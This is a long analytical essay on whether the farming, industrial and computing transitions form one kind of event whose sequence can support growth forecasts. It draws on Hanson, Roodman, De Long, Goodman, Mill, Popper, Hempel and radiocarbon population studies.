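# Whether past technological transitions form one kind, and whether their sequence can be extrapolated

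## The inference from past transitions to the next one

Several economists, physicists and futurists have treated the agricultural revolution, the industrial revolution and sometimes the rise of computing as events of one type, and have used the pattern to predict another. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divided two million years of economic history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, with the economy growing far faster in each era than in the one before. He suggested that another change of similar size could leave the world economy doubling every few weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson changed weeks to days and claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" such a change.

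Arguments of this type have four steps:

1. The author groups several events under one name, such as "revolution" or "growth mode" (Hanson's term for a long period in which the economy grows at one roughly constant rate).
2. The author gives each event a number: a date, the gap since the previous event, or the rate of growth that followed.
3. The author finds a regularity in the numbers.
4. The author assumes that the next event will obey it.

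In work from 1947, described in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), François Meyer picked out four upswings in human development, at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each gap after the first is roughly two-fifths of the one before. If that proportion held, the next upswing would come about 260 years after 1750, near 2010.

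Each step can fail even if the others hold. Meyer's dates might be accurate but mark events that have nothing in common, in which case the first four are no evidence for a fifth. Even if the events are of one kind, their dates could be wrong by centuries. Four dates also give only three gaps, which fit many rules besides a constant proportion. And a regularity that held until 1750 could stop, because growth reaches a limit or because whatever produced the regularity no longer operates. Hanson made the assumption in the fourth step explicit by treating the next jump in the growth rate as a draw from the same distribution as the earlier jumps, and he allowed that the economy may be close to limits that rule out any faster mode of growth.

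### The transitions in question

In this literature, a transition is a large and lasting change in how people produce things. One example is the adoption of farming, which began about 10,000 years ago. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes how a few of the world's roughly four million hunter-gatherers settled down to farm, and how their communities grew so quickly that they made up most of humanity within a few millennia.

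The industrial revolution took place in the past few centuries. According to Hanson's figures in the same article, world output doubled about every 900 years before the revolution and about every 15 years once the new growth rate had stabilized.

Computing is the latest candidate and the least certain. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil charts computing power per dollar from 1939, with the first programmable machines, and traces the trend back through electromechanical devices to the 1880s. He considers it the most important trend in modern civilization. Hanson leaves computing off his list. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he groups computers with fire, writing and plastics as innovations that did not change the growth rate of the era in which they arrived, and he notes that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003.

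### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it takes to double. Under exponential growth, the quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays constant. At 1% a year, it doubles about every 70 years, however large it has become. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table follows two quantities that both start at 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time.

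| Size reached | Year, if every doubling takes 100 years | Year, if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 |
| 32 | 500 | 193.75 |

The waits in the right-hand column are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on. Each is half the time left before year 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years and the quantity passes every finite size before that date. The exponential quantity has only reached 4 by year 200.

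Any constant proportion below one gives a finite total, not just one half. If the first doubling took 100 years and each later one took nine-tenths as long as the one before, the doublings would take 1,000 years in total. But growth can also speed up for ever without becoming infinite at any date. If the doublings take 100, 50, 33 and 25 years (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), their total time increases without limit, so the curve stays finite in every year.

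Roodman writes the exponential and hyperbolic cases as one equation:

ẏ = s · y^(1+B)

In this equation, y is the size of the economy or population, ẏ is the amount it adds per year, s sets the pace, and B measures how strongly the percentage growth rate depends on size. Growth is exponential when B is 0, and when B is 1 the percentage rate doubles whenever the size doubles, as in the right-hand column of the table. Human population came close to this second case. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) reports the economist Michael Kremer's calculation that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size until 1950.

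For any B above 0, the time left before the curve becomes infinite is 1/(B × the current growth rate). In the model fitted in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, B is between about 0.5 and 0.75. If B is 0.5 and the economy grows by 1% a year, the time left is 1/(0.5 × 0.01), or 200 years, which matches the figure in the AI Impacts analysis. The curve can therefore become infinite within a few lifetimes even if growth is modest today, provided that the equation continues to hold.

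### Logarithmic scales

If a quantity has grown a millionfold, its line on an ordinary graph lies flat along the bottom for nearly all of history. Authors therefore use logarithmic scales, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. With a logarithmic vertical axis and ordinary dates on the horizontal axis, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upward.

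In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. The apparent knee of an exponential curve is a product of the graph. It moves when the vertical axis is rescaled, and it disappears on a logarithmic axis, where the curve becomes a straight line.

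Many charts of long-run growth make the time axis logarithmic as well. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the author must choose an end date and count years back from it. Hanson counted back from 2050, a date he called "somewhat arbitrary", and Roodman uses the same year. A hyperbolic curve that becomes infinite in 2050 is a straight line on these axes. Roodman's figures for world output lie close enough to a straight line that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". These charts cannot show anything after 2050, and the 900,000 years from 1,000,000 to 100,000 years before the end date get the same width as the 90 years from 100 to 10 years before it.

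Steady exponential growth appears on this kind of chart as a curve that climbs and then flattens towards the right-hand edge. Hanson suspected that earlier authors had drawn such curves through population data without recognizing them as exponential growth, and had read the flattening as a period of stability. Errors also look small, because an estimate of twice the true value shifts a point by only three-tenths of a tenfold step, and De Long's chart of world output covers seven such steps.

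### Senses of "singularity"

The date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite, year 200 in the table above, is a mathematical singularity. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put one at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic output. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term and remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He quotes Johansen and Sornette's view that a singularity is an idealization that signals an abrupt change of regime.

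In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a limit on prediction, which does not require any quantity to become infinite. He argued that "our models must be discarded" once technology produces intelligence greater than human. He said he would be surprised if this intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and he based these dates largely on the trend in computer hardware. The best analogy he saw for the event was the rise of humans among the other animals.

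Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a social upheaval in which technology changes so rapidly that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He stated in *The Six Epochs* that growth rates would remain finite, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* he calls the word a metaphor and keeps to a date of around 2045. Hanson uses the word more broadly in IEEE Spectrum, for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, and so counts farming and industry as past singularities.

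Evidence for a singularity in one of these senses is seldom evidence for another. A fitted curve that becomes infinite in 2052 must stop describing the world by then, but this could happen because growth slows. Hanson's forecast contains no mathematical singularity, since an economy that doubles every two weeks is still growing exponentially. Vinge's sense is hard to reconcile with extrapolation, because if the old models fail at the event, a rule about how fast economies grow after a transition presumably fails too. Sandberg complains of the opposite confusion, in which people assume that every technological singularity involves an infinite quantity and dismiss the idea as unphysical.

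### Where figures for ancient world product come from

World product is the estimated value of everything the world economy produces in a year. No one measured it before modern times. Our World in Data's long-run series, updated in July 2026, starts in 1 CE, and De Long's goes back a million years. De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of average income.

He took the population figures from Kremer. For incomes he started from the world estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, which then ran from 1820 to 1992. De Long observed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. He assumed that the same relation had held in earlier ages, on the Malthusian view that population growth depends on how far production exceeds bare subsistence. He then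 worked out each period's income from its population growth. Some results from his preferred series, in 1990 dollars, are as follows.

| Date | Population (millions) | Income per head ($) | World product ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 92 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 93 | 0.37 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 109 | 18.5 |
| 1500 | 425 | 138 | 58.7 |
| 1800 | 900 | 195 | 175 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 6,539 | 41,017 |

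Between one million BC and AD 1, population rises 1,360-fold and income per person by less than a fifth. Growth in the series over that span, and on up to 1500, therefore comes almost entirely from population. From 1500 to 2000, population grows about 15-fold and income per person about 47-fold. An author who uses the series to compare the farming era with the industrial era is therefore comparing a rate of population growth with a rate that mostly reflects rising income.

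When Equitable Growth reprinted the paper in 2014, De Long added that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth. People with ample food can increase by about 2.5% a year, but world population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so most people must have lived near subsistence. Skeletal evidence supports his claim about poverty, since men in pre-industrial societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today. However, the same passage gives 69 inches for people before farming, which is hard to reconcile with a series in which income rises slightly after farming begins.

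Roodman doubts that a relation observed while populations were escaping Malthusian conditions can describe periods when those conditions prevailed. He also compares the results of De Long's method with Maddison's later estimates. In Maddison's estimates, income per head falls slightly between the years 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, and then rises to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a substantial rise in the first thousand years, from $404 to $494, and a slight one afterwards. Roodman's own series uses Maddison's figures from 1 CE, assumes $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income moved with population. He concedes that this can mislead over short periods. His world income figure dips between 1300 and 1400, for example, although the Black Death probably raised average income in Europe.

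The measured size of the industrial revolution also depends on whether the figures are adjusted for new kinds of goods. De Long thought that standard figures understate modern growth because they ignore such goods, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of output per head since 1800 by four. World product grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with this adjustment and 59-fold without it. Hanson used the adjusted series. Roodman left the adjustment out, arguing that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800 and that he could not quantify that gain.

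The population estimates agree more closely than the evidence behind them justifies. De Long warned that their closeness does not make them correct, and Roodman attributes it to the habit of copying and adjusting earlier figures. Kremer relied on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for dates from 10,000 BCE, and What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for everything before 1500. One set of error ranges that Roodman adopts widens from ±1% in 2000 to ±25% in 1700, ±75% in 1 CE and ±100% in 10,000 BCE. Its compilers do not say how confident they are that the true values fall within these ranges.

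Only a few scattered estimates of world population exist for dates before 10,000 BCE. Hanson rejected the older ones as "forty year old speculations" and instead used about ten thousand people at two million BCE, from genetic evidence, and half a million at a later date, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman returned to the older figures. He argues that the genetic evidence reflects the breeding population from which living people descend, which may have been much smaller than the number of people alive at the time. Multiplying the area and population density in Weiss's paper gives 9.65 million people, about twenty times the total he printed. Hanson's doubling time for the hunting era, roughly a quarter of a million years, is close to the result of assuming steady growth from ten thousand people at the start to four million at the end. Starting from a hundred thousand people instead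 gives a doubling time of about 375,000 years.

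## What a group of events must share to support a prediction

Even with exact figures for ancient output, a forecaster would still need a reason to expect the next transition to resemble the earlier ones. Only some groups of cases provide such a reason. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman compared pieces of copper with men in a room. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in the room is a third son does not make it more credible that the others are. Both inferences go from one member of a group to the rest, so their form cannot explain why only the inference about copper works. Goodman called a description projectible if its past instances support predictions about new ones.

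### Goodman's riddle

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to say which descriptions are projectible. With 2030 as the cut-off date, a thing is grue if it is examined before 2030 and is green, or is not examined before 2030 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements imply different colours for an emerald first examined in 2031.

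Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it, because whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker starts with. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before 2030 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a green thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and bleen if not.

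Technological transitions raise the same problem. Hanson's doubling times imply that growth sped up about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, which roughly fits the generalization "each transition speeds growth a hundredfold." But "each transition before 2030 speeds growth a hundredfold" fits both cases equally well and predicts nothing about transitions from 2030 onward. If we add that those later transitions leave growth unchanged, it becomes a rival forecast, and no past case counts against the addition.

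A competing rule does not have to include a date. The jump at industry was about a fifth as large as the jump at farming, so perhaps each jump is a fifth as large as the one before. The table shows how fast world output would grow under each rule after a transition in 2031, if output doubled every 15 years until then.

| Rule | Doubling time after the transition |
|---|---|
| Each transition speeds growth a hundredfold | About 8 weeks |
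| Each jump is about a fifth as large as the one before | About 14 months |
| Transitions speed growth a hundredfold before 2030 and not at all afterwards | 15 years |

No one takes the grue hypothesis seriously, because people know that the date on which a gemstone is examined does not affect its colour. They know much less about transitions, and a date may mark a change in a condition that affects growth. Most growth before 1500 was population growth, when more food meant more surviving children. Higher incomes no longer have this effect in rich countries. The claim that "each transition speeds growth a hundredfold while population expands with the food supply" is as restricted as the statement about 2030, but there is a serious reason to think that its restriction matters.

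In his 1975 paper *Grue*, the philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a way to detect such cases. He argued that the observed cases must not owe the property to whatever separates them from the new case. Examined emeralds fail this condition for "grue", because they would not have been grue if no one had examined them, but pass it for "green", because they would have been green anyway. For transitions, one can ask whether farming would have sped up growth so much if population had not responded to food. De Long's figures suggest that it would hardly have done so, but they cannot settle the question, because his method assumes that population responded to food.

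Goodman argued that people should prefer the description that has been used more in past predictions, which he called the better entrenched one. By this rule "green" is preferable to "grue" because people have used it in countless predictions. The rule gives little support to "each transition speeds growth a hundredfold", which only a few authors have used to make predictions. Economists routinely project recent growth rates a few years ahead, so if entrenchment favours any forecast of next year's growth, it favours a rate close to recent ones.

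### Kinds and what they require

Many philosophers have looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in the world instead of in the history of words. W. V. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) proposed that a description is projectible when the things it applies to form a kind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, "dog" and "hurricane" are useful for prediction because their members share clusters of properties, whereas the class of round and green things corresponds only to the property used to pick it out.

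John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that white things have nothing in common except whiteness and whatever follows from it, whereas samples of phosphorus share so many properties that generations of chemists had not discovered them all. He called classes like phosphorus real kinds. For technological transitions to form a real kind, the transitions to farming and industry would have to share many features beyond those used to select them, such as how they spread or how they affected health and the size of settlements. If they have in common only that they sped up growth, they do not form a real kind.

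Mill's contrast is a problem for any author who divides history by its growth rates, as Hanson does. If an event counts as a transition only because growth sped up afterwards, then every transition is followed by faster growth by definition. A forecaster can still learn how much growth sped up each time and how long passed between transitions, but the fact that it always sped up adds no evidence.

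Quine argued that people recognize kinds using an inborn sense of which things are alike, which natural selection has made fairly reliable for matters such as finding food. Scientists then replace this sense with better standards. People notice colour at once, for example, but it matters little in physics, and chemists can compare substances by their molecules. Natural selection has not made the inborn sense reliable for comparing economic eras, so Quine's account would require a theory that specifies how farming and industry are alike, for example that each raised the number of people an acre could support.

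Philosophers disagree about how much the members of a kind must share. Some require an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. Gold's essence is its atomic number, 79. Few biologists expect to find an essence for a species, and Richard Boyd developed a looser account from 1988 onwards with species as a main example. In Boyd's account, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because a causal mechanism keeps them together. Dogs resemble one another partly because they interbreed and share ancestors. This account allows exceptions, so a three-legged dog is still a dog, and we can still reasonably predict that the next dog will have four legs.

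Boyd's account suits history better than an account based on essences, because it allows exceptions. Suppose that transitions usually bring a new source of energy, denser settlement, larger organizations and faster growth. Not every transition would need all four, but something would have to explain why they tend to occur together. One candidate is the feedback in Kremer's work, in which a larger population produces more inventions and the inventions support a larger population. However, this feedback operates all the time, so it could explain why growth accelerates but not why the acceleration would come in a few separate jumps.

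Slater, in *Natural Kindness*, objects that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient. In his view, the cluster's stability is what matters, and a mechanism is only one way to produce it. His proposal would let a forecaster rely on transitions without knowing what causes them, as people relied on the properties of metals long before they knew about atoms. But those people had handled many pieces of metal. With two or three transitions, no one can show from the cases alone that a cluster is stable, so a forecaster who does without a mechanism needs far more transitions than have occurred.

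Muhammad Ali Khalidi, who has extended theories of kinds to the social sciences, argues in *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* that established theories are the best guide to which kinds exist, though they do not decide the matter. He treats a kind as a set of core properties that together cause many others. His 2015 paper *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* uses recessions as an example of a social kind that can exist even if no one has the concept. Transitions could be similar, since the first farmers could start an agricultural revolution without knowing it.

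However, economists have dated many recessions and built theories of them that yield testable predictions about jobs and prices in the next one. To meet Khalidi's standard, "technological transition" would need a comparable place in a successful theory of growth. A theory that explained farming and industry through different causes would not be enough.

Something may also belong to several kinds at once, which is the idea behind promiscuous realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* illustrates this view with psychiatric categories. A historian of energy might group the industrial revolution with the first use of fire, and a historian of the family might group it with the spread of schooling. Both groupings could be sound without supporting a forecast about growth rates. Even copper is projectible only for some properties, since one piece is a good guide to how well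 another conducts electricity but not to its shape.

### Names that organize a story

Historians often group events without meaning to define a class. The philosopher William Whewell used "colligation" to mean bringing observations together under one idea, as Kepler did when he recognized that the recorded positions of Mars lay on an ellipse. Mill doubted that this was an inference. He argued that a navigator who sails all the way round a coast and calls it an island has only summarized what the crew saw. The inference, in his view, was the further claim that Mars would keep to the ellipse, which needed its own support.

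W. H. Walsh later applied Whewell's term to the writing of history. Namura (2020), in *On the role of colligation in historical explanatory competition*, gives the example of the Scientific Revolution, a name for changes in how people saw the world and how they investigated it. Namura also cites Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen, who defines a colligatory concept as one that combines many small events into a larger whole, applies to one time and place, and does not require the events to resemble one another. Kuukkanen's example is the "Thaw" in the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, which covers the release of prisoners, looser censorship and better relations with Yugoslavia. The name describes how these changes belonged together, but we cannot use it to predict when the next thaw will come or how long it will last.

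A historian can defend a colligation for reasons unrelated to prediction. One of Kuukkanen's criteria for judging colligations is comprehensiveness, meaning how much of the evidence the concept covers. Namura imagines renaming the Industrial Revolution an "Agricultural Revolution" because farm output also rose sharply. The new name would be accurate about farming but would leave out the factories and new products. "Industrial Revolution" is therefore the better name for that period in Britain, but that is not evidence that the period belongs in the same class as the adoption of farming ten thousand years earlier.

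Walsh held that a term such as "French Revolution" is always a proper name and never a general classification. C. Behan McCullagh's *Colligation and Classification in History* (1978), whose abstract appears in PhilArchive's *Results for 'colligation'*, explains that Walsh thought the events belong together because they express ideas shared by the people who began them. McCullagh replied that historians also use such terms for groups of events without a common idea. The agricultural revolution must be one of these, since the people who took up farming lived on several continents over thousands of years and had no common programme. Their actions belong together because of their result, which only later observers could see.

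People easily slip from "the Industrial Revolution," which refers to one stretch of history, to "an industrial revolution," which suggests a type of event that might happen again. The general term is legitimate if someone supplies a rule for applying it. For instance, a political scientist could define a "thaw" as a loosening of repression after a dictator's death and collect examples from many countries. Those examples could then support an estimate of how long thaws last.

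The fact that the revolutions really happened also doesn't show that they share anything that would support a prediction. In *Towards a Realist Philosophy of Historiography*, Timmins (2019) argues that historians' accounts are mostly accurate, and he develops a theory of how colligatory terms, which group many events under one name, refer to the past. Even if he is right and "the Industrial Revolution" refers to something as real as the Battle of Waterloo, it could still be as unique as that battle was.

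### Trends and laws

Karl Popper argued against predicting history on the grounds that it is unique. *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, attacks the belief that history follows laws that can be used to forecast its general course. Popper observed that people who hold this belief usually accept that each period has its own regularities, so they look for laws that link one period to the next. A rule about how much growth speeds up at each transition is such a law.

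Popper's objection was that human society has developed only once. A description of that development is, in his words, a "singular historical statement", even if it covers thousands of years. A law applies to every case that meets certain conditions, and testing it requires more cases. Popper compared this to watching a single caterpillar. Even the most careful observation would not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly, although someone who had watched other caterpillars change could predict it.

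Karl Popper accepted that history contains trends, but he argued that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and that historicists overlook those conditions. His example was population growth, which he said could continue for hundreds or even thousands of years and then change within a decade. The growth rate of world population did begin to fall in the 1960s, after rising for centuries. Kremer's rule linking growth to population size also broke down after 1950, and nothing in the earlier data showed when it would fail.

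This is a strong argument against relying on a curve alone, but Popper's account still allows a prediction if the forecaster can identify the conditions behind the trend and show that they will persist. The prediction depends on the laws that connect those conditions with growth, and the forecaster needs evidence for these laws besides the trend itself.

Popper's second argument, set out in the 1959 essay *Historical Laws*, is that no one can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no one can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. This argument seems to apply especially to technological transitions, since they consist largely of new knowledge, but it does not rule out every forecast about them. An insurer can estimate how many fires a city will have next year without knowing which houses will burn. A forecaster might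 likewise estimate the pace of invention without knowing what anyone will invent, though the insurer has the advantage of records of thousands of fires.

Biologists have debated a similar question about species. Michael Ghiselin in 1974 and David Hull in 1978 argued that a species is an individual, as a particular person or nation is. It begins at a certain time and place, changes and comes to an end. Animals are parts of their species, as cells are parts of a body, rather than members of a class. Hull concluded that there are no laws about a particular species, as there are no laws about Napoleon.

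If the world economy is an individual in this sense, then hunting, farming and industry are stages in its life. Stages occur in a fixed order, and later ones depend on earlier ones, as factory towns depended on farms for food, so they are not a random sample. Extrapolating from them can mislead. Children, for example, grow quickly in infancy and again in adolescence. Someone with only one child's height record might expect a third spurt in adulthood, but other people's records show that growth stops.

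Hull's argument does not rule out laws about species in general, and the same reasoning allows laws about economies in general. Finding them would require comparing societies that developed separately.

### Covering laws and independent cases

In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that general laws have much the same function in history as in the natural sciences. On his account, to explain an event is to deduce it from earlier conditions and one or more laws that apply to it. He added that a complete explanation could also have been used to predict the event. If he is right, anyone who claims to explain why growth sped up after farming relies on generalizations that should hold elsewhere.

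Hempel's generalizations are more modest than a law of transitions. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) cites his examples that groups migrate to places with better living conditions and that growing discontent can lead to revolution. Hempel also admitted that most historical explanations are only "explanation sketches", with gaps where the laws should be. His reply therefore supports predictions about what people do under certain conditions, but it does not establish that the succession of whole eras obeys a law of its own. Popper, who held a similar view of explanation, saw no conflict between accepting laws about behaviour and rejecting laws of succession.

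Critics such as William Dray argued that historians can explain events without any laws. Namura, following the philosopher Raymond Martin, separates two claims that both sides had treated as one: that every historical explanation relies, at least implicitly, on some law-like connection, and that historians must state and justify these laws. Martin accepts the first claim but not the second, because a historian need only show that one explanation is better than its rivals. A forecaster has more to justify. The next transition hasn't happened yet, so there are no records against which to compare rival accounts, and the forecast is only as good as the generalization behind it.

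Martin's own example shows how scholars test a generalization with separate cases. Archaeologists disagreed about why the Maya civilization of the southern lowlands collapsed in the ninth century. Some blamed environmental damage from dense populations who cleared forest for their fields, and pointed to recent cases in which grass had replaced forest under similar farming. Critics answered that nearby areas with the same conditions had not collapsed. Both sides treated the Maya collapse as a case that a general claim could cover, rather than as a unique process.

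Farming offers the best opportunity for a similar test because it arose independently in several regions, including southwest Asia and Mexico. To that extent, Popper's picture of a single process is wrong. Researchers can ask whether population growth sped up in each region, and by how much. Finding the same pattern in these separate cases would be much stronger evidence than one series for the whole world.

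But the repetition supports only a claim about farming. Ten independent origins of farming could establish that farming makes populations grow faster without showing what follows industry. Repeated cases of one type of transition also do not add new types, so a forecaster estimating the size of the next jump still has one figure for farming, which may now be more reliable, and one for industry.

Industry is harder to check in this way. It began in Britain and spread by imitation, so the dozens of countries that have industrialized are not independent trials. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who in the 1880s asked whether societies with the same customs had developed them separately or copied them. The ideal evidence for a law of transitions would be several isolated societies that had each passed through farming and then industry. The Americas come closest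 to providing a second case, since people there developed their own crops and cities in isolation, but Europeans arrived before anyone there had industrialized.

### Four tests for a forecast from past transitions

These arguments can be summarized as four tests, although none of the philosophers discussed above sets them out together. A forecast that fails one of them may still come true, but the record of past transitions gives little reason to believe it.

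1. The author fixes membership before looking for the pattern. This means stating a rule for what counts as a transition, without reference to the dates or growth rates that the pattern will describe, and including every event that satisfies it. Otherwise the choice of events can produce the regularity. A good check is whether someone who had never seen the pattern would draw up the same list.

2. The events have a shared cause, which will still operate in the next case. It must explain the feature that the author wants to project. If farming sped up growth by feeding more children and industry did so mainly by raising income, the word "growth" may conceal two different processes. A stable cluster of properties could do the work of a known cause, as Slater proposes, but only with many more cases.

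3. A common measure applies to every event. The author should measure the same quantity each time, with methods that do not favour one period over another. World product satisfies this in name, but De Long's ancient and modern figures come from different methods. A difference between two eras can come from the method as well as from the economy.

4. The parameters are stable, or they change by a known rule. Parameters are the numbers in the pattern, such as the size of each jump or the ratio between successive gaps. If they vary, the author needs evidence for the rule of change beyond the cases that suggested it. Jumps of 280-fold and 60-fold fit the rule that each is about a fifth of the one before, but any two jumps would fit a rule of that form with some fraction, and only a third jump could test it.

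## How alike the agricultural, industrial and computing transitions were

Farming, industry and computing all changed how people produce things, but that similarity alone isn't enough to support a forecast. It also matters how each began, how quickly it spread, and whether it changed the growth of population or income, so the table compares them on these points. For farming and industry, the last row converts Hanson's doubling times into annual rates.

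| | Farming | Industry | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent origins | At least eleven regions | One, in Britain, which other countries copied | Several machines around 1940, all drawing on the same science |
| Time from first appearance to dominance | Several thousand years | About a century in Britain; more than two centuries worldwide, and still incomplete | About 75 years, if dominance means that most people use it |
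| Effect on population | Large in the long run; the early effect is uncertain | Growth rose from about 0.1% a year to a peak of about 2% in the 1960s | None visible; growth has fallen below 1% a year |
| Effect on income per head | Little or none, and health often worsened | Large and lasting, after a slow start | Faster US productivity growth for about a decade |
| Growth of world product, before and after | 0.0003% a year, then 0.08% | 0.08% a year, then about 5% | About 5% a year from 1950 to 1973, then 3% to 4% |

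Researchers disagree about several of these entries, above all the effect of farming on population.

### The origins of farming

*Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, counts at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. Researchers have proposed several more.

People in these regions took up farming independently, but perhaps in response to the same event. The first domesticated species appeared in different regions at surprisingly similar times, around the end of the last ice age, and the earliest domestic cereals are 11,000 to 12,000 years old. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* points out that the rapid climate swings of the ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and that the warmer, wetter conditions that followed favoured farming. If this change in climate set off farming, it cannot also explain industry, and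 the next transition need not follow a similar change.

In any one region, the change to farming took far longer than the word "revolution" suggests. Archaeologists distinguish three stages: people gather wild plants, then cultivate them, and eventually the crops acquire domestic traits, such as seeds that stay on the stalk until harvest. Early finds from the Fertile Crescent in southwest Asia suggested that these stages passed quickly. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, newer finds suggest that people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years, and that domestic traits may have taken thousands more to become fixed. *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture*, on the site of Chogha Golan in Iran, gives a figure of up to 2,000 years for domestication. A date such as "10,000 years ago" is therefore a convention, and another author could reasonably choose one a few thousand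 years earlier or later.

### Population growth among foragers and early farmers

Estimates of world population show almost no growth before 10,000 BC, slow growth from then until about 1700, and fast growth afterwards. *What We Owe the Future* gives typical rates of 0% a year for hunter-gatherers, 0.1% for farmers and 1% since the industrial revolution. It counts everyone who lived between 10,000 BC and 1750 as a farmer, including the many who still foraged, so its figures compare periods and cannot show whether farmers multiplied faster than foragers who lived at the same time.

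Archaeologists use radiocarbon dates to estimate how fast ancient populations grew. A larger population leaves more charcoal, bone and other datable remains, so the number of dated remains from each century is a rough index of how many people were alive. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, collected 7,986 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging, and dropped 86 with margins of error above 300 years. Each remaining date was a range of possible calendar years, with a probability for each. They added up the probabilities for each year across all the dates and corrected the totals for the gradual loss of older material. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the resulting curve rose by about 0.041% a year, which means the population doubled roughly every 1,700 years.

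They compared this rate with published estimates for other places. European societies that were farming, or beginning to farm, had grown at about the same rate, as had the populations of Australia and of North America as a whole. They concluded that climate or human biology, rather than people's source of food, had governed long-run population growth for most of the past 12,000 years. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, agreed that careful analysis of radiocarbon dates can produce reliable population curves.

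If the result holds generally, farming explains little of the jump in growth that Hanson dates to its arrival. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado were already doubling every 1,700 years, not far from the 900 years he gives for the farming era, so most of the speed-up had happened there without farming. The comparison is loose, because Hanson's rate for the foraging era is an average over two million years, which must have included many collapses, and because people had only recently reached the Americas and had empty land to fill. But De Long's world population figures imply about the same rate as in Wyoming and Colorado, roughly 0.04% a year, between 10,000 BC and AD 1.

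Radiocarbon curves miss rapid changes in population. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, list growth rates that anthropologists have measured among recent foragers, from 0.26% a year for the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa to 2% for the Ache of Paraguay. At 1% a year, a hundred people would become billions in less than 2,000 years, so foraging populations must have repeatedly grown quickly and then crashed. Tax records of Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries show this pattern, with populations growing by 1% to 3% a year between crashes. One crash, from 1645 to 1655, coincided with complaints about scarce game.

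Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population with such cycles, drew 5,000 dates from it and applied the usual procedure to see whether radiocarbon dates would reveal them. The resulting curve missed the cycles and followed only the average population level. A rate of 0.04% therefore describes how fast that average rose over thousands of years, not how fast people multiplied when conditions were good. They think the long-term rate depended on how much food the environment could provide.

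Farming could therefore have caused a large surge that would not show up in a long-run average. Suppose a population takes up farming, grows by 0.5% a year for 300 years and then stays level for 2,700 years. It ends about four and a half times as large, but its average growth over the 3,000 years is only 0.05% a year. A forager population that grew slowly and steadily would have nearly the same average.

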